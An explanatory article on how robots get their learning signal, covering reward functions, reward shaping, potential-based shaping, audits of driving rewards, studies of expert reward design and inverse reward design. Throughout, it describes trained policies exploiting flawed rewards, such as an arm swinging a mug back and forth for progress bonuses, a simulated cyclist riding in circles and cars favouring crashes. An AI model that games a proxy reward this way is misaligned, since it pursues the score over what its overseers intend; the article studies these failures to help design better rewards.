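# Ground truth for robot learning: expert reward functions, defined goals and human feedback

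## What a learning robot takes as the truth about its task

In robot learning, engineers let a machine improve from data or practice instead of programming each of its movements. A welding arm that repeats one fixed motion doesn't need this, but an arm that has to pick up any mug from anywhere on a desk usually does, because nobody can write down all the movements in advance. Learning requires a signal that separates good attempts from bad ones, and this signal is the robot's ground truth. Training changes the robot until it scores well on the signal, but the training process won't reveal whether the signal itself is wrong.

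People supply the signal a robot learns from in several ways. An expert can write a formula that scores what the robot does. Someone can define a goal and a test for whether the robot has reached it. People can also give feedback by demonstrating the task, correcting the robot while it moves, comparing two of its attempts or rating one.

### A mug and a laptop

An invented example lets us compare these signals on one task. The owner of a robot arm wants it to carry a mug across a desk to a marked spot, with a laptop in between. On path A, the arm carries the mug straight over the laptop and arrives after 4 seconds. On path B, it goes around the laptop and takes 6 seconds. In attempt C, the arm never moves. The owner values a delivered mug at 10, subtracts 1 for every second, and subtracts 20 for passing over the laptop, because a spill there would be expensive.

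| Attempt | Delivery | Time | Laptop | Worth to the owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: over the laptop, 4 seconds | +10 | −4 | −20 | −14 |
| B: round the laptop, 6 seconds | +10 | −6 | 0 | 4 |
| C: the arm never moves | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

So the owner would prefer B to nothing, and nothing to A. Nobody shows the robot these values. Outside an invented example, nobody would have them either. If asked to describe the job, the owner would probably say "put the mug on the mark" and think of the laptop only once the mug was hanging over it.

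### Policy, trajectory, reward and return

Engineers divide time into steps, for instance one per second. At each step the robot is in some state *s* (where the arm, the mug and the laptop are) and takes an action *a*, such as a small turn of its joints. It chooses the action using a rule called its policy, usually written π, which may give each possible action a probability. A trajectory, written τ, is the sequence of states and actions in one whole attempt, such as A, B or C. The same policy can produce different trajectories, since the mug may start somewhere else or slip in the gripper.

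A reward is a number for a single step, and the reward function *R* is the formula or model that produces it. Adding up the rewards along a trajectory gives the return:

G(τ) = R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + …

The factor γ (gamma) is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1. At γ = 1, every reward counts in full. Below 1, a reward counts for less the later it comes. Suppose the only reward in the mug task is 10 at the moment of delivery, and γ is 0.9. Path A then has a return of 10 × 0.9⁴, about 6.6, and path B has 10 × 0.9⁶, about 5.3. Path A, which passes over the laptop, has the higher return because it is faster, although the reward function contains no term for speed. In the formal definition, γ is part of the task, but Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) point out in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that in practice people tend to pick a value that makes the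 learning algorithm work.

Reinforcement learning methods search by trial and error for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average of G over all the trajectories the policy might produce. Engineers cannot observe that average directly, so they estimate it by running the policy several times and taking the mean return. Control engineers describe the same goal as minimising a "cost", which is the return with its sign reversed.

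Some robots learn without a reward. In imitation learning, engineers fit the policy to the actions of a person who performed the task. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of learning systems for robots, uses a mug task to explain that imitation compares the movement the policy proposes with the movement an expert made in the same situation, while reward-based learning works from evaluated outcomes. For an imitating robot, the expert's actions are the ground truth, including any clumsiness.

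### Objective, fitness and reward

People can mean any of three things by a robot's "goal", and much confusion about rewards comes from switching between these meanings.

The task objective is what the people responsible want the robot to achieve, including what they have not said. In the mug example, it is the last column of the table. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, listed what that column would have to contain for a self-driving car: progress towards the destination, time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear, the passengers' experience, and the effects on everyone outside the vehicle. The weight of each depends on whose interests count and where the car drives. They looked for a way to measure how well a scoring formula matches all those interests, but found none.

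Fitness, written *F*, is the number designers use to judge a trained policy. It has to be measurable, so they often settle for a yes-or-no test of success. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026), a comparison of methods for writing and revising reward functions, gives the example of a robot that must pick up a cube and hold it at a target height for two seconds. Fitness is the share of test attempts with a successful hold, so eight out of ten gives F = 0.8. The robot trains on a separate reward, which is the sum of three terms for reaching the cube, lifting it and keeping it up.

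For the mug, a natural fitness test is to run the trained arm a few times and count how often the mug ends up on the mark. Paths A and B both get a perfect score, and C gets zero. The owner would rank them B, C, A from best to worst, because the test doesn't measure what would anger the owner most about A.

This has also happened in actual experiments. In the same comparison of reward design methods, the researchers trained a simulated assistive robot to scratch a patient's itch. The policy scored at least 75 per cent on the benchmark's own hand-designed reward function, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms. Although only two of the researchers rated the recorded behaviour, pressing that hard is clearly not a good way to scratch an itch.

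The reward is what the robot maximises during training, and it can work better when it differs from fitness, the measure used to judge the robot. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) showed this in *Where Do Rewards Come From?* with a simulated forager on a six-by-six grid, with food in one corner and water in another. The forager's fitness was the number of time steps on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not add to fitness directly, but the forager could not eat while thirsty, and after it drank, thirst returned with a one in ten chance at each step. They trained foragers under 3,240 different reward functions, for lifetimes of 75,000 steps, and compared their fitness. Many reward functions led to higher fitness than the best one based only on hunger, and all of these included a penalty for thirst. The most successful penalty was small, 0.04 per step. Some reward functions made quenched thirst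 so attractive that the foragers drank far more and ended with lower fitness.

Singh, Lewis and Barto's forager ate more when it was rewarded for something that did not count as fitness. The result depends on the forager having to learn within a limited lifetime. A learner with endless time and perfect exploration would not need the hint about water. Real robots are much more like the forager. A sparse reward, which comes only on success, gives an untrained arm nothing to learn from until it happens to succeed. Designers therefore usually replace it with a dense reward, which comes at many steps along the way but no longer matches fitness.

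### The reward design problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto also put the search for a good reward into mathematical form. In the notation that Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Eureka*, use, and that much later work has adopted, the reward design problem is to find

R* = argmax over R of E[F(A_M(R))]

The expression is easiest to read from the inside out:

- *R* is one candidate reward function, out of a whole space of candidates.
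- *M* is the world the robot learns in: the possible states, the possible actions, and the rules by which actions change states. It may be a real desk or a simulated one.
- *A_M* is the learning procedure. It takes in a reward function, trains a robot in *M*, and puts out a policy.
- *F* takes that policy and gives it a fitness score.
- *E* is the expected value, an average. Training and testing both involve chance, so the same reward function can produce a good policy on one run and a useless one on the next.
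- "argmax over R" picks the candidate for which this average is highest, and *R\** is the winner.

By this definition, a reward function *R* is good if training on it leads to high fitness, whether or not it looks like a sensible description of the task. Singh, Lewis and colleagues point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* that if the candidates include fitness itself, turned into a reward, the best reward can never do worse than it and may do better. They also leave the discount factor out of *F*, because it is a setting of the learner and a meal counts the same toward fitness however late it comes.

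The mug example shows how the expression works and where it stops helping. Suppose the designers try two reward functions, with ten training runs each. The first gives 1 on delivery and 0 otherwise. In four runs the arm reaches the mark by chance and learns to deliver, and in the other six it ends up standing still, so average fitness is 0.4. The second adds a small reward for every centimetre the mug gets closer to the mark. All ten arms learn to deliver, so average fitness is 1 and the designers choose this reward function. But suppose every arm that delivers takes the short way, over the laptop. The chosen reward function is then worth −14 to the owner on average, while the rejected one is worth −5.6 because six of its ten arms did no damage. The designers solved their reward design problem correctly but picked the worse robot, because *F* counted deliveries and ignored damage to the laptop.

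The learning procedure belongs inside the formula too, though people often leave it out when they talk about rewards. *R\** is the best reward for a given learner in a given world, and a different learner may need a different one. Booth and colleagues trained simulated learners on the same reward functions while changing the discount factor, the learning rate or the algorithm. They ranked the reward functions by the resulting task performance, and the rankings were largely uncorrelated from one setting to another. *MLREF* (2026), a paper on generating reward functions with language models, therefore seems to go too far in claiming that the choice of reward function entirely determines the behaviour a robot learns, on the grounds that nothing else in the learning objective is specific to the task.

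*F* can be hard to obtain. Ma and colleagues assume that a designer can learn a policy's fitness only by testing it, so each reward function requires a full training run. They use "ground-truth reward function" for the scoring rule behind *F*, which designers use to judge policies, and not for the signal the robot trains on. In *REvolve* (2024), a study of simulated driving, people watched the trained policies and their judgments supplied the fitness. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025), on a car-racing game, assumes that fitness is unavailable during the search for a reward. In all three papers a language model proposes the reward functions, but the formula is the same when a person writes them.

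### Who supplies the signal, and when

Expert reward functions come from engineers or researchers who know the task and, usually, the learning algorithm. Each function is a formula or short program over quantities such as distance, contact force and speed. The expert writes it before training starts, watches what the robot learns, and rewrites it. For example, the human-written rewards that Ma and colleagues compared with their system came from the researchers who had designed the tasks. This work has to be repeated for each new task, and in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) give the growing effort as a reason to look for alternatives.

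A defined goal requires less work from the person. Someone describes an outcome with a position, a picture or a sentence, and a test decides whether the robot has reached it. *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Wan and colleagues, 2025) gives the reward as 1 if the state accomplishes the goal and 0 if not. The owner of the mug could state the goal in one sentence. People do their work before training, and the test then runs automatically on every attempt. Someone still has to build a test that recognises a mug on a mark, and the goal doesn't specify the route the robot should take.

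Human feedback comes from people who can do the task, or can at least tell when it is done well, even if they can't write down what they know. The mug's owner could steer the arm along path B, push it aside as it approached the laptop, or watch recordings of A and B and pick B. People mostly give demonstrations before training, corrections while the robot moves, and comparisons and ratings once it has produced something to judge. *Learning Rewards*, a lecture from Stanford's reinforcement learning course CS 224R, describes comparisons as easier for people to give, since they don't require an example of the task done right. But they usually take more human time, because people may have to keep judging while the robot trains. An algorithm then has to turn the feedback into a reward or a policy, which requires an assumption about how often people choose what they really prefer.

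Newer systems blur these lines by training one large model on many tasks to score any attempt from video and an instruction. Liang and colleagues collected 114 methods of this general kind and sorted them by what their scores represent. Some estimate the probability that the robot has finished the task, while others estimate its progress, which of two attempts is better, or the future return. All of these are called rewards. In the mug example, a model that only compares attempts can rank B above A, which is enough to choose between them. But it can't determine whether either attempt is better than leaving the mug where it is, and by the owner's figures only B is.

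## What a written reward function tells a robot to do

Experts usually write a reward function as a weighted sum. They pick a handful of features, which are quantities that the robot or its simulator can measure at each step, and multiply each one by a weight:

R(s, a) = w₁f₁(s, a) + w₂f₂(s, a) + … + wₙfₙ(s, a)

A robot gains reward for features with positive weights and loses it for features with negative weights. Knox's lecture *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems* reproduces a typical example that Min and colleagues published in 2019 for a self-driving car. At each step the car earns (v − 40)/40, where v is its speed, between 40 and 80 km/h. It also gains 0.5 for overtaking, loses 0.25 for changing lanes and loses 10 for a collision, so ten steps at top speed make up for one crash.

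*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (Shi and Knox, 2026) gives several reasons for writing a reward function as a weighted sum of features. Weighted sums keep the computation manageable, people can read them, and designers can put any curve or threshold they need into the features. Multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves the best policy unchanged, so only the ratios between the weights matter.

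The mug owner's values have this form, with weights of 10 for delivery, −1 for each second and −20 for passing over the laptop. If the engineer who writes them down forgets the laptop penalty, then, without discounting, path A scores 10 − 4 = 6, path B scores 10 − 6 = 4, and leaving the mug alone scores 0. If training works, the arm carries the mug along path A, over the laptop.

The engineer notices and adds a laptop penalty, *p*. Path A now scores 6 − *p*, so path B wins only if *p* is more than 2. With a penalty of 3, the arm takes the longer path and the reward looks fixed. Then someone leaves a pile of books on the desk, and the detour takes 10 seconds. Path B drops to 0 while path A still scores 3, so the arm goes over the laptop again. Only a penalty above 6 makes path A worse than not moving at all. Watching the arm on the clear desk would not have shown that 3 was too low, because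 the arm takes path B there whether the penalty is 3 or 7.

Adding a constant to the reward can change the best behaviour. Suppose the engineer adds 3 to the reward for every second to keep the numbers positive. Each second of carrying then gives a reward of 2 instead of −1, so the arm gets the most reward by taking as long as it can. Knox points out that such a shift is harmless only when every possible attempt from a given state lasts equally long.

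### What the sum takes for granted

A weighted sum describes the task correctly only if the designers have listed everything that matters, because whatever they leave out has a weight of zero. Knox and colleagues give the example of a driving reward with a term for progress and none for the passengers, so the car gets no penalty for braking and accelerating hard. Abouelazm, Michel and Zöllner (2024), in *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, found nine driving papers that left out comfort. Many others gave every collision the same penalty, whether it was a bump at walking pace or hitting a pedestrian at speed.

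Designers also have to be able to measure what they list. No sensor measures passenger discomfort, so they need a stand-in. A robot can often score well on a stand-in without doing what it stands for. Abouelazm and colleagues point out that a car rewarded for distance travelled still earns reward when it drives away from its destination. Shi and Knox suggest using several stand-ins at once, chosen so that a robot can satisfy all of them only by roughly doing the task. But measures can overlap, and if one term penalises collisions and another penalises repair costs, the robot is penalised twice for the same accident.

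Even a sensible measure can have odd consequences. When Knox and colleagues tried to write a term for progress, they began with the share of the route completed. That measure gives a taxi that always stops halfway the same score as one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, though the researchers would much rather use the second.

The weights are hard to choose because the features come in different units. Most of the papers that Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed add their terms without explicit weights, which the reviewers criticise for giving safety no priority over progress. Leaving out the weights doesn't avoid the choice, because the size of each term then determines how much it counts. Knox and colleagues propose converting everything into money. Governments already do this for some outcomes. In 2020, the US Department of Transportation valued preventing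 one statistical death at $11.6 million. The owner of the mug could likewise price the laptop and a second of waiting.

Adding the terms together also assumes that enough of one can make up for a lack of another. That may be wrong for a task where success means both arriving and not hitting anyone. Some researchers rank the goals instead, so that the robot considers comfort only once it has met the safety requirements. Abouelazm and colleagues note that strict ranking cannot handle two equally important goals, and that someone still has to set by hand the threshold at which each goal counts as met.

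### Paying for progress

Designers often add rewards for steps that look helpful, so that an untrained arm has something to learn from before its first delivery. This is called reward shaping.

Suppose the engineer keeps the owner's three weights, including the one for the laptop, and adds 1 for every 10 cm the mug moves closer to the mark, with no penalty for moving away. The mark is 120 cm from the start, and the arm moves the mug at 30 cm per second. Path B now earns 4 + 12 = 16. But the arm can also swing the mug 30 cm forward and 30 cm back, well clear of the laptop. Each swing takes two seconds, which loses 2, and the forward half earns 3, for a net gain of 1. Swinging for a full one-minute attempt earns 30, almost twice as much as delivering the mug. The highest-scoring plan is to swing for 54 seconds and then take path B, for a total of 43.

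In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated bicycle rider with a reward for moving towards the goal and no penalty for moving away, as Klassen (2016) recounts in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. The rider rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around the starting point.

Khabibullaev and Dandekar (2026), in *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance*, tested the same kind of bonus with a modern learning algorithm. Their simulated agent had to cross a nine-by-nine grid through a single gap in a wall or in a line of lava. In 20 training runs with a "closer only" bonus, no agent learned the task, and nearly all moved in loops when tested.

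*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) shows that even a small bonus that rewards a means as if it were an end can lead to severe misalignment. The danger arises when the robot can rarely collect the real reward but can easily keep returning to a useful intermediate state. The mug task fits this description because the arm can deliver the mug only once per attempt but can approach the mark repeatedly.

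### Shaping that cancels out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that doesn't have this problem. The designer gives every state *s* a number Φ(s), called its potential, which says how promising the state is. The bonus for moving from *s* to the next state *s′* is the change in potential, with the new potential discounted:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

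The robot earns this bonus when it moves to a more promising state and pays it back when it returns. To see what happens over a whole attempt, take one with three steps, through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The return discounts each bonus by one more factor of γ, so the bonuses add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + [γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁)] + [γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀)

Every potential in between is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels. After *T* steps, the sum is γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀). If the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an attempt ends, only −Φ(s₀) is left, which is the same for every route from the same start.

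For the mug, the potential can be −1 for each 10 cm still to go, so it is −12 at the start and 0 on the mark. With γ = 1, swinging forward earns 3 and swinging back loses 3, so repeating the swing only wastes time. Every attempt gains 12 by the end. Path B scores 16, leaving the mug alone scores 12 and path A scores −2. These have the same order and gaps as the owner's scores of 4, 0 and −14.

Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, stress that the potential must also be zero when an attempt runs out of time. If the engineer forgets this, an arm that never moves gets no bonus while path A still gets its 12, so path A scores only 2 points below doing nothing instead of 14. If the laptop penalty were also 15 instead of 20, path A would score higher than doing nothing.

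Ng and colleagues proved that adding a potential-based bonus leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. Klassen's slides go through the argument. Q*(s, a) is the highest expected return available after taking action *a* in state *s*. Shaping lowers it by Φ(s) for every action, so the best action stays the best. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of shaping may change which policy is best, unless the designer knows more about the world or its rewards.

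The theorem takes the original reward as given. If the engineer forgets to include the laptop in that reward and then adds the potential, path A scores 18 and path B scores 16, so the arm still goes over the laptop.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. Wiewiora showed in 2003 that, for a learner that keeps a table of estimated values for each action, potential-based shaping has the same effect as adding the potential to its starting estimates, so those estimates matter a great deal. Müller and Kudenko gave a learner on a 25-by-25 grid the ideal potential, the true best return from each state. It learned quickly when its estimates started at 0, but when they started at −1 or 1, it hadn't settled on a good policy after 100,000 training steps. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions against assuming that Wiewiora's equivalence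 carries over to neural networks, which most robots now use.

Training can also become more dangerous. Khabibullaev and Dandekar gave their agent a potential based on its straight-line distance to the goal. In the first 500,000 steps of training, 53 per cent of its attempts ended in lava, against 23 per cent without shaping. The potential was negative everywhere except at the end of an attempt, where it was zero, so falling into lava gave the agent a bonus for all the remaining distance at once. Halfway along the route, a step into lava earned about 0.5, and the best step towards the goal earned about 0.12. The bonuses add up to the same total however an attempt ends, so dying is never the best policy, but an untrained agent learns from individual steps.

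In the end, the straight-line potential brought no clear benefit over no shaping. Agents trained with a potential based on the shortest path through the gap did better, crossing the lava in 93 per cent of final tests, compared with 76 per cent without shaping. But in the wall version of the task, when the agent could see only a five-by-five area, 3 of 10 runs with this potential never learned, while all 10 unshaped runs learned. The cause is still unknown.

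The mug's potential also measures straight-line distance, and the straight line passes over the laptop. A well-trained arm would still choose path B, but during training the bonus might lead it to move across the laptop many times.

### Nineteen driving papers

Knox and colleagues applied eight checks to the rewards in 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving, published between 2017 and 2020. They studied ten of the papers in detail, mostly by writing to their authors. A reward that fails any of the first four checks has a flaw, while the last four only give reason to look more closely.

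| Check | Sign of trouble | In the driving papers |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe shaping | The reward pays for a way of driving as well as for outcomes | 13 of 19, and arguably 2 more |
| Wrong order | People agree that one drive is better, but it scores lower | 7 of 9 rewards |
| Wrong risk | Gambles pay off that people would refuse | 9 of 9 rewards |
| Loopholes | The trained car repeats unwanted behaviour that earns reward | One mild case, a racing car that stuck to the middle of the track |
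| Missing features | Something people care about has no term | No count |
| Redundant features | Two terms measure the same outcome | No count |
| Trial-and-error design | Designers adjust the reward until the car learns well | All 8 papers whose authors described their process |
| Incomplete description | The paper omits part of the reward or of the task's definition | 9 of 10 |

The shaping terms rewarded cars for habits such as keeping to the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. These are usually good, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from an unpredictable pedestrian. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues studied in detail used shaping. None of the eight separated the shaping from the real reward or discussed a guarantee like the one Ng and colleagues had proved two decades earlier.

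To test whether reward functions rank outcomes as people would, Knox and colleagues compared two imaginary drives. In one, the car drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination, and in the other it stays parked. Nearly anyone would choose the parked car. Nine of the reward functions could be scored on this comparison, and seven gave the drive that crashed the higher score. In an example from Knox's lecture, a car earns 1 for each of four stretches of progress and loses 1 for the crash that follows, so it ends with 3, while the parked car gets 0.

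A car trained on one of these seven rewards wouldn't learn to crash if it could arrive safely, since arriving safely scores even higher. The wrong order matters when the car can't arrive safely, for example because it drives badly or something blocks the road. Abouelazm and colleagues describe a car that is stuck behind an obstacle and loses a little reward for every moment it waits. If the wait is long enough, the car loses less reward by hitting the obstacle than by waiting.

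### How many crashes a reward will pay for

Even a reward that ranks a crash below staying parked can put up with far too many crashes. Knox and colleagues measured this by looking for the point of indifference, where driving with some risk of a crash has the same expected return as not driving. If *p* is the probability of arriving safely, that point is where

G(parked) = p × G(arrives) + (1 − p) × G(crashes)

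The same calculation applies to the mug. Suppose path B is worth 4 when it goes well, but the gripper sometimes lets go and the mug spills on the laptop, for a reward of −40. One spill cancels the reward from ten deliveries, so trying raises the arm's expected reward as long as it spills less often than once in eleven tries. An owner who would accept only one spill in a thousand tries needs a penalty of 4 × 999, or nearly 4,000.

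Knox and colleagues converted each driving reward's indifference point into kilometres per collision and compared it with American crash statistics. As a deliberately low bar, they estimated the crash rate of drunk 16- and 17-year-olds by multiplying that age group's crash rate by 37. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would still have favoured driving over not driving for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenagers. The estimate is rough, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, but neither point explains a gap of that size.

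These results describe driving research up to 2020, and newer reviews have focused on other questions. Abouelazm and colleagues found no method in the literature for validating driving rewards besides these eight checks, and objected that nobody can apply them by hand to every situation in real traffic. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) groups the reward terms in use by purpose. One is a small bonus for every time step without a collision, which a parked car would also receive.

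The indifference test is easy to apply to more recent rewards with published numbers. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (2025) gives simulated cars 1 for reaching the goal and takes away 0.75 for a collision. The simulation lets cars continue after a collision, so one that hits something and still arrives scores 0.25, more than a car that never sets off. Even if a collision always prevented the car from arriving, driving would score higher on average than staying put as long as the car crashed on fewer than four trips in seven.

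*Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) uses a reward of 25 for success and penalties of 10 for hitting a vehicle and 15 for hitting a pedestrian or cyclist. Counting only these terms, the expected reward for driving stays positive until the car hits another vehicle on five trips in seven, or a pedestrian or cyclist on five trips in eight. Safe reinforcement learning usually also limits risk through a separate constraint, so the trained car may be more cautious than the reward alone implies. But the figures show that designers were still setting crash penalties far below what a human driver's standards would require.

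One practical argument for low penalties is that high ones can stop a robot from practising. Suppose an arm spills once in twenty tries and earns 4 for each try without a spill. With a spill penalty of 4,000, it averages about −196 per try, so it learns to stand still. That is the right decision for such a clumsy arm, but it can't become less clumsy without moving. With a penalty of 40, it averages 1.80 per try and keeps practising.

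Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen, but they think designers should address it by changing the training method. Designers could start with a policy that already drives reasonably well. They could also write the true reward with the risk tolerance they want on real roads, and use a lower crash penalty only as temporary shaping, raising it to its full value as the car improves. Knox and colleagues consider a permanently low penalty a poor solution anyway, because the penalty needed to keep a car practising without making it reckless changes as it learns. They left a practical demonstration of learning from a reward that passes the checks to future work.

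*CaRL* (Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues, 2025) replaced the usual collection of shaped terms with one main term, the share of the route completed. When the car breaks a rule, the attempt ends or a multiplier reduces the reward. On longest6 v2, a test in the CARLA driving simulator, cars trained this way clearly outperformed others trained by reinforcement learning with more complicated rewards. A simpler reward can still rank outcomes badly, though. If ending the attempt were the only penalty for a crash, a car that crashed halfway would keep the reward for half the route and score above a parked one.

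*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) also multiplies a car's progress by factors for safety, speed and comfort. It scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds, and a collision sets the score for the whole stretch to −5, so progress within that stretch can't make up for a crash. But the car keeps its reward from earlier stretches, so a long drive that ends in a crash can still score better than staying parked if the penalty is small enough compared with the reward for ordinary driving.

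## How reward functions get designed, by people and by language models

Engineers almost always design reward functions by trial and error. They propose one, train a robot on it, watch what the robot does, then revise the reward and train again. In the mug example, the engineer forgot the laptop penalty, added one of 3 after seeing the arm pass over the laptop, then found that it had to be more than 6 when there was a pile of books on the desk. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* mentions a joke name for this process, "graduate student descent", after gradient descent, the standard way of training neural networks. When Booth and colleagues surveyed 24 practitioners, 92 per cent had used trial and error for their most recent reward function. According to Ma and colleagues, 89 per cent in the same survey thought the result was sub-optimal.

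An engineer can watch a trained robot to see how a reward works with one learning algorithm in the situations the robot encountered. The same reward may fail with another algorithm or in situations that nobody tested.

### Rewards that suit only one learner

Booth and colleagues found that rankings of reward functions barely carry over from one learner to another. They tested this in a small world called Hungry Thirsty, adapted from Singh, Lewis and Barto's forager, which can't eat while thirsty. An agent's performance is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. Each reward function is four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not. Booth and colleagues took these numbers from nine values between −1 and 1 and excluded combinations that obviously reward staying at the water, which left 5,196 reward functions. They trained ten agents on each one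 for every learner setting they compared.

They then ranked the reward functions by the agents' performance and compared the rankings using Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, −1 when one reverses the other, and about 0 when they are unrelated. Changing the discount factor from 0.99 to 0.8 gave a correlation of 0.07 between the rankings, and changing the learning rate gave 0.11. They also compared four learning algorithms on 107 reward functions that experts had written. The highest correlation between two algorithms was 0.25, and the other five pairs fell between −0.08 and 0.13.

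The same reward function could produce very different results depending on the discount factor. One function gives 0.1 when the agent is fed and not thirsty, and −1 otherwise. Agents trained on it with a discount factor of 0.8 were fed for roughly 87,000 to 102,000 of their 400,000 training steps. With a discount factor of 0.99, they were fed for 5,000 to 20,000 steps.

Tuning a reward function to one learning algorithm makes it hard to compare algorithms fairly. If a robot performs worse after a researcher removes a component from its algorithm, the component may have been useful, or the researcher may have tuned the reward with that component in place. Booth and colleagues recommend writing two reward functions, one that defines the task and one that anyone may change as a setting of the learning algorithm.

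### Thirty experts and a small grid

To study how people design rewards, Booth and colleagues gave 30 experts an hour each with Hungry Thirsty. Most were doctoral students, and all had studied, used or researched reinforcement learning. They chose the four reward values, the algorithm and its settings, then trained agents and watched the results. On average, each expert tried about four reward functions. Any of the available algorithms could have learned from the plain reward for being fed, but 97 per cent of the experts used a shaped reward.

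A reward function counted as valid for a layout if the best policy under it kept the agent fed as well as the best policy under the plain reward did. Although the world was very small, only 47 per cent of the experts had written a reward that was valid when food and water were in opposite corners. When food and water were in adjacent corners, 83 per cent had.

The main cause was that 83 per cent of the 30 experts judged how good it is to be in each state and gave better states higher rewards. But a learning algorithm maximises the sum of rewards over time, so an agent may collect more reward by staying in a mediocre state forever than by heading for a good one that is hard to reach. Only 30 per cent of the experts mentioned rewards adding up.

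One expert gave 1 for being fed and not thirsty, 0.3 for hungry but not thirsty, −0.35 for fed but thirsty, and −1 for hungry and thirsty. This ranking of states looks sensible, but when food and water are nine steps apart, the greatest distance on that expert's grid, the best policy is to stand at the water and never eat. An agent that does this is always hungry, but it earns 0.3 per step if each drink keeps thirst away. An agent that goes to eat earns 0.3 on each of nine steps to the food, then 1 per step for about ten steps until thirst returns, and loses 1 on each of nine steps back. Its total is 3.7 over 28 steps, or 0.13 per step.

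The same mistake is easy to make with the mug. Suppose an engineer gives the arm a reward of 0 per second while the mug is far from the mark, 0.5 per second while it is close, and a one-time reward of 1 for putting it down, which ends the attempt. Hovering next to the mark for 50 seconds earns 25, so the arm never puts the mug down.

One participant explained that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty would make the agent collect reward at the water instead of looking for food, but still submitted a reward function that gave 0.5 for that state. The function was valid only when food and water were close together.

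Many experts also abandoned a reward function that was better than the one they submitted. Of the 22 who had tried several reward functions and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, 15 had earlier tried one that did much better than their final choice with at least one of three standard algorithms. Booth and colleagues count this as overfitting. The test is strict because it ignores the algorithm and settings the expert chose for the reward, and a large gap with one of the three algorithms was enough. The study also covers only one task, and the experts had only an hour. Still, people who work on real robots face much harder tasks and usually have no exact measure of performance to check their reward against.

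### A written reward as evidence

The experts' rewards mostly worked in the easy layouts and often failed in the hard ones. A robot could allow for this if it knew which situations the designer had in mind. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea by treating a written reward function as evidence about what the designer wants. The robot has to interpret that evidence in the context of the environment the function was written for.

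They first need a model of the designer. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in the world they tested:

P(R_written | R_true, M_tested) ∝ exp(β × E[G_true(τ)])

Here τ is the trajectory that a robot following the written reward would take in the tested world, and G_true(τ) is its return under the reward the designer really wants. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The number β says how good the designer is. At β = 0 the designer writes rewards at random, and at a high β almost always picks one that works well. Bayes' rule then turns the model around:

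P(R_true | R_written, M_tested) ∝ P(R_written | R_true, M_tested) × P(R_true)

P(R_true) is the robot's prior, the probability it assigns to each possible true reward before it sees the written one. The model needs a lot of computation because it must also cover every other reward the designer could have written and work out how a robot would behave under each. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found a shortcut in which the robot works out what the written reward would make it do in the tested world, then treats that behaviour as if the designer had demonstrated it β times.

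Suppose the engineer designed the mug reward on a desk without a laptop. The reward gives 10 for delivery and −1 per second, with no term for laptops. The arm goes straight to the mark in 4 seconds, for a return of 6. The return would be 6 whether the true penalty for passing over a laptop was 0 or 20, so the engineer would be equally likely to write this reward in either case. If the robot assigned the two penalties equal probability before seeing the reward, it still does afterward.

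Then someone puts a laptop on the desk. If the penalty is 0, path A is worth 6, and if it is 20, path A is worth −14. The average is −4, while path B is worth 4 either way, so the robot goes around the laptop, even though nobody has told it about laptops. A robot that took the written reward literally would score path A at 6 and go over the laptop.

The robot chooses path B if it gives the penalty of 20 a chance of more than one in ten. But the result depends on which possibilities the robot considers. The empty desk doesn't rule out that the owner likes mugs to pass over laptops. If a penalty of 20, no effect and a bonus of 20 are all equally likely, they average out to 0, path A is worth 6 again, and the arm goes over the laptop.

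Hadfield-Menell and colleagues discuss this kind of problem in their appendix. Maximising the average over several possible rewards is the same as maximising one averaged reward, so the robot's uncertainty no longer affects its choice. They therefore have the robot plan for the worst case, by drawing a sample of possible true rewards and picking the trajectory whose lowest value across the sample is highest. With the three possibilities above, path A is worth −14 at worst and path B is worth 4, so the robot takes path B.

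"Inverse Reward Design" tests its method in a grid world called Lavaland. The simulated designer wrote a reward for a world of dirt, grass and a target. The robot then moved to maps where 5 per cent of the cells were lava, which the reward didn't cover. Robots that used inverse reward design and planned for the worst case entered lava in far fewer runs than robots that took the reward literally. The method also worked in a version with no feature for lava, where the robot had only 50 raw sensor readings per cell. It worked less well when the reward depended on a classifier trained to recognise dirt, grass and target, because the classifier had to label lava as one of the three and sometimes labelled it as the target.

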